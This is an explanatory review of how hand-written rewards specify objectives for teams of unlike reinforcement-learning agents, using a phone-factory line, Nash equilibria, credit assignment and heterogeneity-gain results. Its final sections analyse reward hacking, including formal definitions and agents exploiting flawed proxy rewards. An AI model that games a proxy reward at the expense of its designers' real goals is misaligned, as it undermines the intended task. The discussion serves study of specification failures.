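# Reward Engineering as a Bottleneck in Specifying Objectives for Teams of Unlike Agents

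## How a reward sets the task for one agent and for a team

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent acts and a reward function returns a number, and training changes the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The agent gets no other description of its task, so whoever writes the reward function sets the objective. Reward engineering means writing that function by hand and tuning it until the agent behaves as intended. When different kinds of agents learn together, such as drones and ground vehicles, or successive machines on a factory line that differ in speed and purpose, a single number has to measure how well all of them work.

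### One agent

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the reward function r(s, a) returns a number. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing: for every state it gives a probability to each available action. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted return,

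J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over chance events and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. With γ at 0.9 it counts for practically nothing.

This formula depends only on r and γ. If the designer cares about noise but r has no term for it, two policies that differ only in noise have the same return, and training does not favor the quieter one. The overall scale of the reward does not matter, because doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. When a reward has several terms, the ratios between their weights therefore determine the task, and most of the tuning in reward engineering adjusts those ratios.

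### Several agents, with one reward or with many

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each of its n agents has its own set of actions, and the next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. The agents need not see the whole state. Each receives its own observations and must choose its actions based on what it has observed so far. The reward function takes the state and the joint action and returns a single number, the team reward, which every agent receives. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that the shared reward makes the problem cooperative and the local views make the decision-making decentralised. Centralised training for decentralised execution is a common compromise in which the algorithm may use information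 about the whole system during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

In a Markov game, each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ and therefore its own return Jᵢ. The rewards may coincide, conflict or partly overlap. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the partially observable version of this model and treat the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which all the rᵢ are identical.

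Once each agent has its own return, "the best policy" stops being a clear idea, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. The most common substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, the joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

Jᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

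where π₋ᵢ* stands for the policies of all the other agents, held fixed. The definition applies to teams with a shared reward too, and there it has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take an invented case: two machines in a row, each of which can run slow or fast for a single step, and a team reward that both receive.

| | Second machine slow | Second machine fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First machine slow** | 6 | 4 |
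| **First machine fast** | 0 | 10 |

Running both machines fast is a Nash equilibrium, because the reward would fall from 10 to 4 if only the first slowed down and to 0 if only the second did. Running both slow is also a Nash equilibrium. If only the first machine speeds up, work piles up in front of the second and the reward drops to 0. If only the second speeds up, it burns energy waiting for work and the reward drops to 4. The team then gets a reward of 6 when it could get 10, and neither agent can raise the reward by changing speed alone. Proving that a method reaches a Nash equilibrium is therefore weaker than proving that it reaches the team's best policy.

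With separate rewards, the gap can be worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each lose 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

### Ways in which agents differ

Agents are heterogeneous when they differ in what they observe, what they can do, what role or ability they have, or what they are meant to achieve. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) defines these differences formally by checking, for each part of the formal model, whether it is the same for two agents. *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge* (Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that provides concrete cases, such as a simulated team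 of aircraft and ground vehicles that searches for moving targets.

The small quadcopters in that benchmark sense in all directions but only at short range. The fixed-wing aircraft, called Observers, have a forward-facing camera with a narrow field of view and a longer range, so the two types would observe different things from the same spot.

**Actions.** In Speaker-Listener, an older and much simpler test task, one agent can only send messages and the other must move to the landmark they indicate, so neither could carry out the other's policy.

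Two agents can have the same list of actions and get different results from it. Hu and colleagues divide these differences into two kinds. The first concerns how the world acts on the agent. For example, they give some agents a higher top speed, so the same command carries them further. The second concerns how the agent acts on the world. In their example, one group of agents pushes nearby objects away and another pulls them in. In the aircraft benchmark, these differences in ability amount to a division of labour. Observers are fast but cannot get close enough to a target to reach it, quadcopters can reach targets but run out of battery, and ground vehicles keep to the roads but can recharge the quadcopters.

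**Goals.** Hu and colleagues' example is two groups of agents that have to travel to different landmarks. Formally, the agents' reward functions differ.

Hu and colleagues also define a fifth type, a difference in policy, which training produces and the designer does not start with. It can appear even among nominally identical agents, such as units that settled into different roles in several battles from a StarCraft benchmark.

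A single team reward can, in principle, accommodate agents that differ in observation, action and ability. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has its own observations and actions, and the reward function can depend on the joint action in any way. In a small example from Wang and Lawry, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team reward is the first agent's choice. Both agents always receive the same reward, but they are not interchangeable, because only the first can influence it.

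If two agents have different reward functions, a team reward has to combine them, usually as a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. Wang and Lawry prove that the team's expected return is then the same weighted sum of the individual returns. The weights therefore decide which agent's goal gives way when they conflict. Suppose one joint policy gives the two agents returns of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 5. With equal weights, the first policy wins by 12 to 10. If the second agent's weight is three times the first's, the second policy wins by 20 to 16. The rewards r₁ and r₂ don't determine which weighting is right, so the designer has to choose. Using another rule, such as setting the team's reward to that of its worst-off agent, is also a decision about the trade-off. Wang and Lawry also show that two agents of different types under their own rewards can become interchangeable under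 the summed reward.

A team reward can in principle express a task for unlike agents, but the agents may still fail to learn the task from it. Dansereau and colleagues ran standard algorithms on their benchmark, which uses a shared reward throughout. MAPPO, which uses information about the whole team during training, did very well on the simpler tasks but less well as the team became more mixed. IPPO, which trains each agent independently, outperformed it in the most diverse scenarios.

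### A production line with three agents

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated mobile phone factory to test a method that learns rewards from comparisons. The factory is small enough to describe in full and has a hand-written reward.

The line has three stages, each run by one agent: surface mounting, where components go onto the circuit board, assembly, and testing. Each stage has a buffer in front of it, a queue with a fixed capacity. At each step, a random number of new tasks, drawn from a Poisson distribution, arrives at surface mounting. Each stage passes its completed tasks to the next until they leave testing as finished phones. At each step, each agent also picks a low, medium or high speed, which makes 27 joint actions. A higher speed clears more tasks from the agent's buffer but uses more energy. An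 episode lasts 250 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99.

As heterogeneous teams go, this one is mild. All three agents see the same six numbers, namely the capacity of each buffer and how many tasks are in it. All three have the same three options by name. They differ in ability, since the throughput and energy cost behind "high" vary from stage to stage, and in role, since each occupies a different place in the flow. Their goal is common to all of them. At each step the team reward is

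r = 0.5 × (tasks finished) − 1.0 × (tasks overflowing) − 0.02 × (energy used)

The first term counts only tasks that leave the test stage, so surface mounting and assembly earn nothing directly for their own output. A board that surface mounting completes now can add to the reward two steps later at the earliest, and only if both other agents process it.

The overflow term counts the tasks lost across all three stages because they arrive at a full buffer. (The simulation has to count them before it cuts the queue back to capacity. Taken literally, the paper's formula uses the queue after the cut, so it would always give zero.) An agent can cause this penalty at a stage it does not run by passing on tasks faster than its neighbour can absorb them.

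The last term penalizes energy use, again summed over the stages. Without it, there would be little reason to run a machine below full speed, except to limit buildup in the next buffer.

The three weights set how the outcomes trade off against each other. One lost task cancels two finished ones, one finished task offsets 25 units of energy, and avoiding one overflow offsets 50. Suppose that in some step the line finishes four tasks, loses one in front of assembly and uses 30 units of energy. The reward is 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and all three agents receive it, including the test agent, which may have done everything right. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is the problem of credit assignment. The weights also depend heavily on the designer's judgement. If the energy weight were 0.2 per unit instead of 0.02, a finished task would offset only 2.5 units, and the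 best policy might well be a slower line that makes fewer phones. Whether 0.02 is correct depends on what electricity and phones are worth to the factory, which training cannot determine.

### The bottleneck claim and the responses to it

Several researchers regard reward engineering as the field's main obstacle. Mu and colleagues write that designing a single reward function for agents with diverse roles and objectives "can be both difficult and infeasible". Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that reward engineering "remains a persistent bottleneck in multi-agent reinforcement learning". They consider the problem manageable for one agent but "intractable" for many.

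There is better evidence that designing a reward for a team of unlike agents is difficult than that it is infeasible. When agents share a goal, a suitable team reward can exist however much they differ, so "infeasible" would have to mean that people cannot find one with reasonable effort. The production line does not show this, because its three-term reward works well enough for Mu and colleagues to use it as the standard their own method has to match. Su and colleagues' position paper proposes five experiments to test its thesis but reports no results. Difficulty is much easier to believe, and most research on the subject assumes it and pursues one of four responses.

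One approach is to keep the single reward and repair it, for instance by adding intermediate rewards or by estimating what each agent contributed to the team's result. Another is to learn the reward from data, either from judgements of which of two behaviours is better or from demonstrations of the task. Su and colleagues favour using large language models to write the reward function from a description in ordinary language or to judge the resulting behaviour. Some researchers keep the objectives separate. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) give the team one number per objective at each step and state the desired trade-off separately as a set of weights.

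## Why one reward is hard to write for agents that differ

A team reward is hard to write for several reasons. Some arise whenever many agents learn together, even if the agents are identical, while others arise with as few as two agents if they differ. The distinction matters to a designer because a method that helps a large team may not help a mixed one.

### Exchange rates between outcomes

In Mu and colleagues' phone factory, the reward adds 0.5 for each finished task and subtracts 0.02 for each unit of energy used, so one task offsets 25 units of energy. A small change in one of these numbers can reverse the best policy, even though neither looks alarming by itself.

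Suppose that running a stage fast gets one more phone finished and uses 15 more units of energy. At the original energy weight, running fast is worth 0.5 − 0.02 × 15 = +0.2, so the agent should do it. At a weight of 0.04, it is worth 0.5 − 0.04 × 15 = −0.1, so the agent should not. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.033. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.03 therefore has no effect on this decision, but raising it from 0.03 to 0.035 makes the machine slow down. A designer tuning the weight by trial and error gets little warning of where such thresholds are.

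A single agent can have this problem too, but unlike agents add more switching points, all governed by the same weight. Three identical machines would share one switching point. Suppose one extra phone takes 10 units of energy when assembly is holding up the line, 15 when surface mounting is, and 30 when testing is. The three stages then switch at weights of 0.05, 0.033 and 0.017, so at the original weight of 0.02, the first two should speed up and testing should not. A designer who thinks testing is too slow can lower the weight to 0.015, but the weight applies to the whole line. Assembly and surface mounting will then also run fast when an extra phone takes between 25 and 33 units of energy, which they previously avoided.

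Much of this difficulty disappears if the factory knows what electricity and phones are worth. One weight is then correct, and if that weight makes a testing machine run slowly, the machine should run slowly. The problem is worst when nobody knows the prices. Mu and colleagues give the example of a team in which mobile robots explore terrain while stationary robots guard key locations, and they warn that balancing the two rewards can produce fragile designs. They report no experiment on this example, but the designer would have to specify how much newly mapped ground makes up for an hour of guarding.

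Giving each role its own weights avoids the side effects on other stages, but the designer has to choose more numbers. A single reward with three terms has two ratios to set, while three roles with three terms each have nine weights and so eight ratios, including those that compare a gain in one role with a loss in another.

### Finding one agent's part in a shared number

A reward with perfect weights still has to teach each agent something. Credit assignment is difficult because an agent sees only the team's total.

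A simple model shows how quickly the information thins out. Let the team reward be the sum of n contributions, one from each agent, that vary independently and by the same amount. If each contribution has variance σ², the total has variance nσ². The covariance between one contribution and the total is σ², since the other contributions are independent of it, so the correlation is

σ² / (σ × √n σ) = 1/√n

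With three agents, that correlation is 0.58. With 100 agents it is 0.1, so each agent accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the reward it is trying to learn from.

That effect comes purely from the number of agents, but a difference between agents can produce it in a team of two. If one agent's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the other's has a standard deviation of 10, the total has a variance of 1 + 100 = 101. The first agent accounts for about 1 per cent of that variance, and its correlation with the team reward is 0.0995, the same as for one member of a team of 101 equal agents. It would take roughly 400 independent episodes for that correlation to be two standard errors from zero, while the second agent's influence would be detectable almost at once.

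An agent whose reward term varies little can still be important. A guard that prevents a rare break-in hardly changes the daily total, and an agent that already does its job steadily will vary less than one that is still experimenting. The designer could multiply the less variable term by ten to make both agents' effects equally visible in the total, but this would also change how much their contributions count relative to each other, so the reward would specify a different task.

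The real learning signal is messier than a correlation, but it behaves in a similar way. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make an action more likely when a high return follows it. If the return belongs to the whole team, every other agent's random choices enter the calculation. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of one agent's update as approximately

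σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) × σ²(others)

where N is the number of agents. They checked this in a one-step game in which each agent sends one unit of demand to one of N resources with different capacities, and all agents share a congestion cost. The game is simple enough to compute the true gradient and measure the noise around it. The variance was 8.9 with five agents and about 5,700 with 1,500. (The growth is somewhat faster than the formula suggests, since the team grew 300-fold and the variance about 640-fold.)

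Yang and Liu then trained teams of dispatchers that place computing jobs on servers. Rewards were negative, so scores closer to zero are better. With two agents, the standard algorithms MAPPO and IPPO matched their new method. With five, MAPPO scored −21.6 and IPPO −23.0, compared with −11.0 for the new method. With ten, they scored −29.4 and −28.7, compared with −9.7, although they trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Noise probably explains part of this gap, but the new method also uses a model of an efficient system from queueing theory, which would help even a team with no noise problem.

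*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It trains teams of language models on either a shared reward or an individual signal that estimates how the result would change if one agent were absent. For one of the roles, the individual signal's noise was 41% of the shared reward's with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine. In the nine-agent teams, agents trained on the individual signal beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, all four of the paper's predictions about training failed, and lower noise brought no improvement. Poor credit assignment may therefore do little harm to training in a small team of similar members.

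Large teams can also succeed on a shared signal. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) simulated a bottleneck modelled on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. Between 20 and 200 automated vehicles learned when to hold back and when to enter. The outflow is a single number for the whole road, and each vehicle affects it only after many seconds, so it is hard to tell whose action helped. Throughput still rose by 20 per cent when 5 per cent of vehicles were automated and by 33 per cent when 40 per cent were.

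All those vehicles ran the same neural network, which probably helped a lot. Each vehicle's experience trains the controller they all use, so 200 weak signals add up. Agents with different jobs cannot pool their experience as freely.

The standard method for training language-model teams treats unlike agents as if they were alike. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a question-answering team with three roles: a verifier that decides whether the team has enough evidence, a search agent that looks things up when the verifier asks, and an answer agent that writes the reply. Under the standard method, the team attempts each question several times. The method subtracts the average reward across those attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every agent active in an attempt learns from the same result.

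The group's average reward can suit one role and misfit another. Suppose the team makes ten attempts at a question. Eight succeed without a search. The other two use the search agent once each, and one of them succeeds. The group's average is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so a success scores +0.33 and a failure −3. The failure therefore has nine times as much weight as the success in the search agent's policy update. With the search agent's own average of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.5, the two attempts would have scored +1 and −1.

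Feng and colleagues prove that the squared size of an agent's updates grows mainly with

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities over the steps in which agent k was active. For the search agent above, this comes to (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6. With its own statistics in place of the group's, it would be 1.

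In one experiment, three separate copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the three roles. The team-wide average led the team to stop calling its search agent, and the team answered 28.0 per cent of questions correctly, against 43.8 per cent when each agent had its own average. A single model working alone answered 42.1 per cent correctly. The other search experiments showed no such collapse. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the team scored 34.5 with the team-wide average and 36.9 with separate averages. When all three roles shared one 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 41.5 and 42.5.

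The reward in this experiment was about as easy to write as a reward can be, since it only recorded whether the final answer was right. The damage came from judging all the agents by the same standard when they worked on different proportions of easy and hard cases. The experiment is good evidence that unlike agents have trouble learning from a shared reward, but weaker evidence that people have trouble writing one.

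### Whether the reward makes specialising worthwhile

The designer of a team reward has to choose the weights and also how to combine the agents' contributions, whether by adding them, averaging them, or taking the best or the worst. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) show in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* that this second choice decides whether a team gains anything by dividing up the work.

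Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team reward is the score of the worse task. A task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, which suits a job that one agent can do alone, such as finding an object. If each agent takes a different task, both tasks score 1, so the team reward is 1. If the agents behave identically, their best option is to split their effort evenly, so both tasks score 0.5 and the team reward is 0.5.

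Now let a task's score be the average of the two efforts instead of the larger one. Specialists give each task (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and identical agents give it (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, so the team gains nothing from specialising. The designer has removed the reason for having roles with a change that could look like a technicality.

In the general version, N agents spread their effort over M tasks. An inner rule T turns the efforts on each task into a task score, and an outer rule U turns the task scores into the team reward. Amir and colleagues define the heterogeneity gain as the best reward available to agents that may behave differently, minus the best reward available to agents that must all behave the same way. They prove that this gain depends on the curvature of the two rules.

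Curvature here means how a rule's score changes when the same total effort is divided more unequally. For example, an inner rule might raise each effort to a power t and add the results. With t = 2, efforts of 1 and 0 score 1, while two efforts of 0.5 score only 0.5. Concentrated effort scores higher, and mathematicians call such a rule Schur-convex. With t = ½, the concentrated efforts still score 1 but the even ones score 1.41, so spreading effort scores higher and the rule is Schur-concave. With t = 1, both score 1.

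If the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the team reward rises with every task score, specialising increases that reward unless the best plan for identical agents is to put everything into one task. If the inner rule is Schur-concave, specialising brings no gain. By contrast, a strictly Schur-convex outer rule removes the gain if the task scores always add up to the same total, because the whole team then does best by putting everything into one task.

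The gains for two agents and two tasks are as follows. The figures in brackets apply when each agent must commit to a single task.

| Team reward | Task score: smaller effort | Task score: average effort | Task score: larger effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worse task** | 0 (0) | 0 (0.5) | 0.5 (1) |
| **Average of tasks** | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| **Better task** | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The middle of the top row shows that the benefit of specialists depends on whether agents can divide their effort, as well as on the reward formula. Specialists offer no advantage under averaging if each agent can split its effort between tasks. Otherwise, identical agents leave one task untouched, and specialists gain 0.5 under the same formula.

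Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by training teams whose agents share a neural network and teams whose agents each have their own. In a one-step game with two agents, the gains were 0.504 and 0.496 where the theory predicts 0.5, and close to zero elsewhere. With four agents and four tasks, the paper describes the match as exact, which is true when each agent picks a single task. But when agents can divide their effort among tasks, the gains were 0.69 and 0.72 against a predicted 0.75.

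The pattern also held in simulations with moving agents. In a navigation task, where effort means closeness to a goal, the gain was 0.21 when the reward counted only the larger effort on each task and only the worse task. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, the same combination gives a reward only when both escapees have been caught, and chasers with separate networks beat those with a shared one by 3.47 on the game's own scale. The football test is perhaps the most useful to a designer, because the two-layer formula was only part of a larger reward. One agent had to score while another blocked an opponent, and the gain was 1.76 for worse task and larger effort, compared with 0.01 when both rules were averages.

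The group also built a search procedure that adjusts the reward to widen the gap between the two kinds of team. The procedure started from plain averages and moved the inner rule towards the larger effort and the outer rule towards the worse task, in line with the theory.

These results apply only awkwardly to teams of unlike agents, because the theory assumes that the agents are equally able and that swapping two of them leaves the reward unchanged. It explains when interchangeable agents should come to behave differently. Amir and colleagues remark that when agents have built-in differences in ability, different behaviour is often trivially necessary. How the reward treats those differences still depends on its form, as a small extension of the example shows.

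Suppose agent 1 is twice as effective at task 1 as at task 2, agent 2 is the reverse, and the team reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the agents' average contribution to it, each agent should work only on its strong task, and the team scores 1. If a task's score is the smaller of the two contributions, each agent should spend a third of its effort on its strong task and two-thirds on its weak one, so that every contribution equals 2/3. A designer who chose the smaller contribution to prevent slacking would lead each agent to spend most of its effort on the task it is worse at.

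The theory also leaves out learning. When eight agents choose among eight tasks and are rewarded only if all eight pick the same one, the theory predicts no difference between teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network, since both can agree on a task. In training, however, agents with separate networks ended up 0.75 behind those with a shared network on a scale from 0 to 1, although the result varied widely between runs. Agents choosing at random would all agree about once in two million attempts. The number of joint actions grows with the number of agents, and Su and colleagues list this growth among the reasons that team rewards are hard to shape. A shared network eases the problem by moving every agent in the same direction at once. Amir and colleagues found that longer training closes the gap between the two kinds of team.

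Agents with identical networks can still behave differently. When agents in the navigation task were given a sensor that detected nearby teammates, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensor's range grew, because agents with the same network could see each other and head for different goals. Whether separate networks help under a given reward therefore depends partly on what the agents can observe, which is not part of the reward formula.

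### Agents that learn at the same time

An agent that learns alone faces a fixed environment. In a team, each agent's environment includes the other agents, which change as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. As the other agents change, the behaviour that a fixed reward function favours in each agent can reverse.

The two-machine line from the previous section shows the reversal. The team reward was 6 if both machines ran slow, 10 if both ran fast, 0 if only the first ran fast and 4 if only the second did. Let p be the probability that the second machine runs fast. The expected team reward is then 10p if the first machine runs fast and 6 − 2p if it runs slow, so the first machine should run fast only if p is above one half. Running slow is better at p = 0.4 (5.2 versus 4), and running fast is better at p = 0.6 (6 versus 4.8).

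The second machine has a different threshold because the two occupy different places in the line. It should run fast whenever the first runs fast with probability above one sixth. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.4. The second machine then learns to run fast more often while the first learns to run fast less often, and the result depends on how quickly each learns. If the second's probability passes one half before the first's drops below one sixth, the first begins to run fast more often too, and the team ends at 10. Otherwise both settle on slow, and the team gets stuck at 6.

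This makes it hard for the designer to tell whether the reward is at fault. A designer who saw only that the team was stuck at 6 might rewrite a sound reward when the problem could be the learning rates. Two identical machines with a symmetrical reward could also get stuck, so non-stationarity comes from having several learners. Differences between agents add to it by giving them different thresholds and often different learning speeds.

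Non-stationarity also makes old data unreliable, which is a problem for the many algorithms that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that in a team these records become outdated, because the same action in the same situation may now bring a different reward and lead to a different next state. They trained their own vehicles on outdated records without correcting for this, and were surprised at how well it worked.

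Su and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a reward "optimized for today's co-players may fail tomorrow". They suggest that a reward which produces cooperation at iteration 1,000 may induce defection at iteration 2,000, but they report no experiment in which this happened. The traffic study is weak evidence against their conclusion. Its learned policies could be made to work across different shares of automated vehicles, while hand-designed controllers deteriorated as soon as the share changed. However, only the number of cooperating vehicles changed, and the vehicles were all of one kind, so the study did not cover the harder case of a new type of partner.

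### Qualities that have no formula

Some of what people want from a team is difficult to express as a number, such as the "fluid teamwork" and "graceful motion" that Mu and colleagues mention. Su and colleagues take the instruction to collaborate efficiently to mean little duplicated effort, a sensible division of tasks, smooth handoffs and graceful recovery from failure, and they argue that a weighted sum loses much of that meaning.

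Smooth handoffs in the phone factory, for example, are hard to express as a reward. A smooth handoff might mean that queues stay steady, so the designer could penalise changes in their length, but a line whose buffers are always full would then earn a perfect score. The designer could instead penalise the time a stage spends waiting for work, but the agents can reduce that by keeping long queues in front of every stage, which brings the line closer to overflowing. Using both penalties along with the existing one for overflow might work tolerably well, but it would add two weights to a reward that already had three.

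This is the least tested of the mechanisms. Neither paper measures how well people do when they try to write such formulas, and "no formula" may only mean that nobody has found a good one yet. The problem also arises with a single robot, which can move gracefully or clumsily, but mixed teams give the designer more qualities to define. In the search team of aircraft and ground vehicles described earlier, a good handoff between a fixed-wing aircraft and a quadcopter means passing on a target's position in time. Between a quadcopter and a ground vehicle, it means meeting at the right place before the battery runs out. A measure of one handoff does not capture the quality of the other. Three types of agent form three pairs of unlike partners, and ten types form 45.

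## How that difficulty produces specification failures

When a phone line runs too slowly, the reward may be bad, or the agents may have failed to learn from a good one. These problems need different repairs, and the designer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which one is present.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the designer of the phone factory wants all three machines to run fast, but after training they run slow. The designer may have rewarded the wrong goal. With the tenfold energy weight from earlier, a slow line may score higher, in which case training worked correctly. Or the goal may be right, but training may have credited the wrong agent. If surface mounting sped up in the same steps in which testing lost tasks, the team reward was low in those steps, so training discouraged surface mounting's good choices. Or the team may have settled in a poor equilibrium, like the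 two machines that stay at a reward of 6 because neither can reach 10 by changing only its own speed.

A specification failure, in the strict sense, is unwanted behaviour that scores well because the reward does not express what its designer wanted. Only rewarding the wrong goal causes this kind of failure. Misplaced credit and poor equilibria make a team score badly even when the reward expresses what the designer wanted.

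The designer can test for that difference by running the line as intended, with hand-set speeds if necessary, and adding up the written reward. If the slow line scores higher than the intended one, the reward is at fault. If the intended line scores higher, training is at fault, and the designer can then change one agent's behaviour at a time while holding the others fixed. If a single change raises the team reward, training missed an improvement within one agent's reach, which suggests a problem with credit assignment or too little training. If no single change helps, the team is in an equilibrium. The test only works if somebody can produce the intended behaviour, and people often turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know how to produce it.

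The traffic study by Vinitsky and colleagues has a likely example of a poor equilibrium under a sound reward. Their reward counted the vehicles leaving the bottleneck, which is the quantity they wanted to increase. Yet they warn that learning probably gets stuck when the road is fully congested. The road clears only if inflow drops for a while, and one vehicle holding back hardly changes the inflow, so no vehicle gets evidence that clearing the road is possible.

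The boundary of the wrong-goal category is also unclear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but acknowledges that the distinction is fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task. If the phone factory's simulator counted overflow only after truncating the queues, the agents could overfill every buffer without penalty, and a programmer could fix that by changing either the reward or the order of events.

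### When a written reward is hackable

Researchers speak of reward hacking when training on an imperfect written reward, the proxy, leads to poor results on the true reward, which stands for what the designer really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the returns under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

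J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but has a lower true reward (1 versus 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe. If one plan scores higher than another on this proxy, it cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, so its true reward is at least as high even if only the other plan cleans the kitchen.

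This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, scores 0.6 on the two-room proxy and has a true value of 0.6. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each one multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. If policies can vary a little in every direction, some small change will therefore raise the return under one reward function and lower it under the other, unless both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, these exceptions are the only unhackable pairs. Considering only policies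 that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, but for any finite list of policies, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem concerns a single decision-maker, but it also applies to teams. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent that sees the full state, as each one in the phone factory does, faces an ordinary one-agent problem. A completely safe team reward would therefore have to rank that agent's policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards does not depend on the agent at all. This would have to hold for every agent, whatever policies the others follow.

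A hand-tuned weight is unlikely to meet that standard, but missing it may do no harm. Suppose the correct weight on energy is 0.03 per unit and the designer wrote 0.02. The two weights lead to different decisions only when an extra phone takes between about 17 and 25 units of energy. None of the three stages in the earlier example falls in that range, so the error doesn't change their decisions. A fourth machine that needed 20 units per extra phone would make the wrong decision. Each new kind of agent brings its own trade-offs, which makes it more likely that one will fall in the range where the error matters.

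Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the factory's slightly wrong energy price would make its reward hackable only if training left the line earning less true reward than before.

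Specification failures also depend on how well agents optimize the proxy reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied the capacity, training time, observations and actions of agents that learned from faulty rewards. More capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the true reward fell sharply once capability crossed a threshold. A mixed team could have the same problem when the designer upgrades one type of agent, because the upgraded agents might exploit a flaw in the reward that the older ones never found.

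### Pushing costs onto a neighbour

A designer who worries about credit assignment may give each agent a local reward for its own output. In the production line, this reward creates a specification failure almost immediately.

Suppose surface mounting earns a reward of 1 for each task it passes on. Assembly has a full buffer and can handle 5 tasks per step, and testing keeps up with assembly. If surface mounting sends 8 tasks, assembly clears 5 and the other 3 overflow and are lost. Surface mounting earns 8, while the team reward, leaving out energy, is 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5. If surface mounting sends 5, it earns 5 and the team earns 2.5. The local and team rewards are therefore a hackable pair, and the policy that maximizes surface mounting's reward harms the team.

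The rates below hold once the queue has adjusted to each speed.

| Tasks sent per step | Surface mounting's local reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.5 |

The two rewards rise together up to 5 tasks, so a designer who tested the local reward on a slow line would see nothing wrong with it. The problem appears when the surface-mounting agent learns to work faster than the neighbouring agent.

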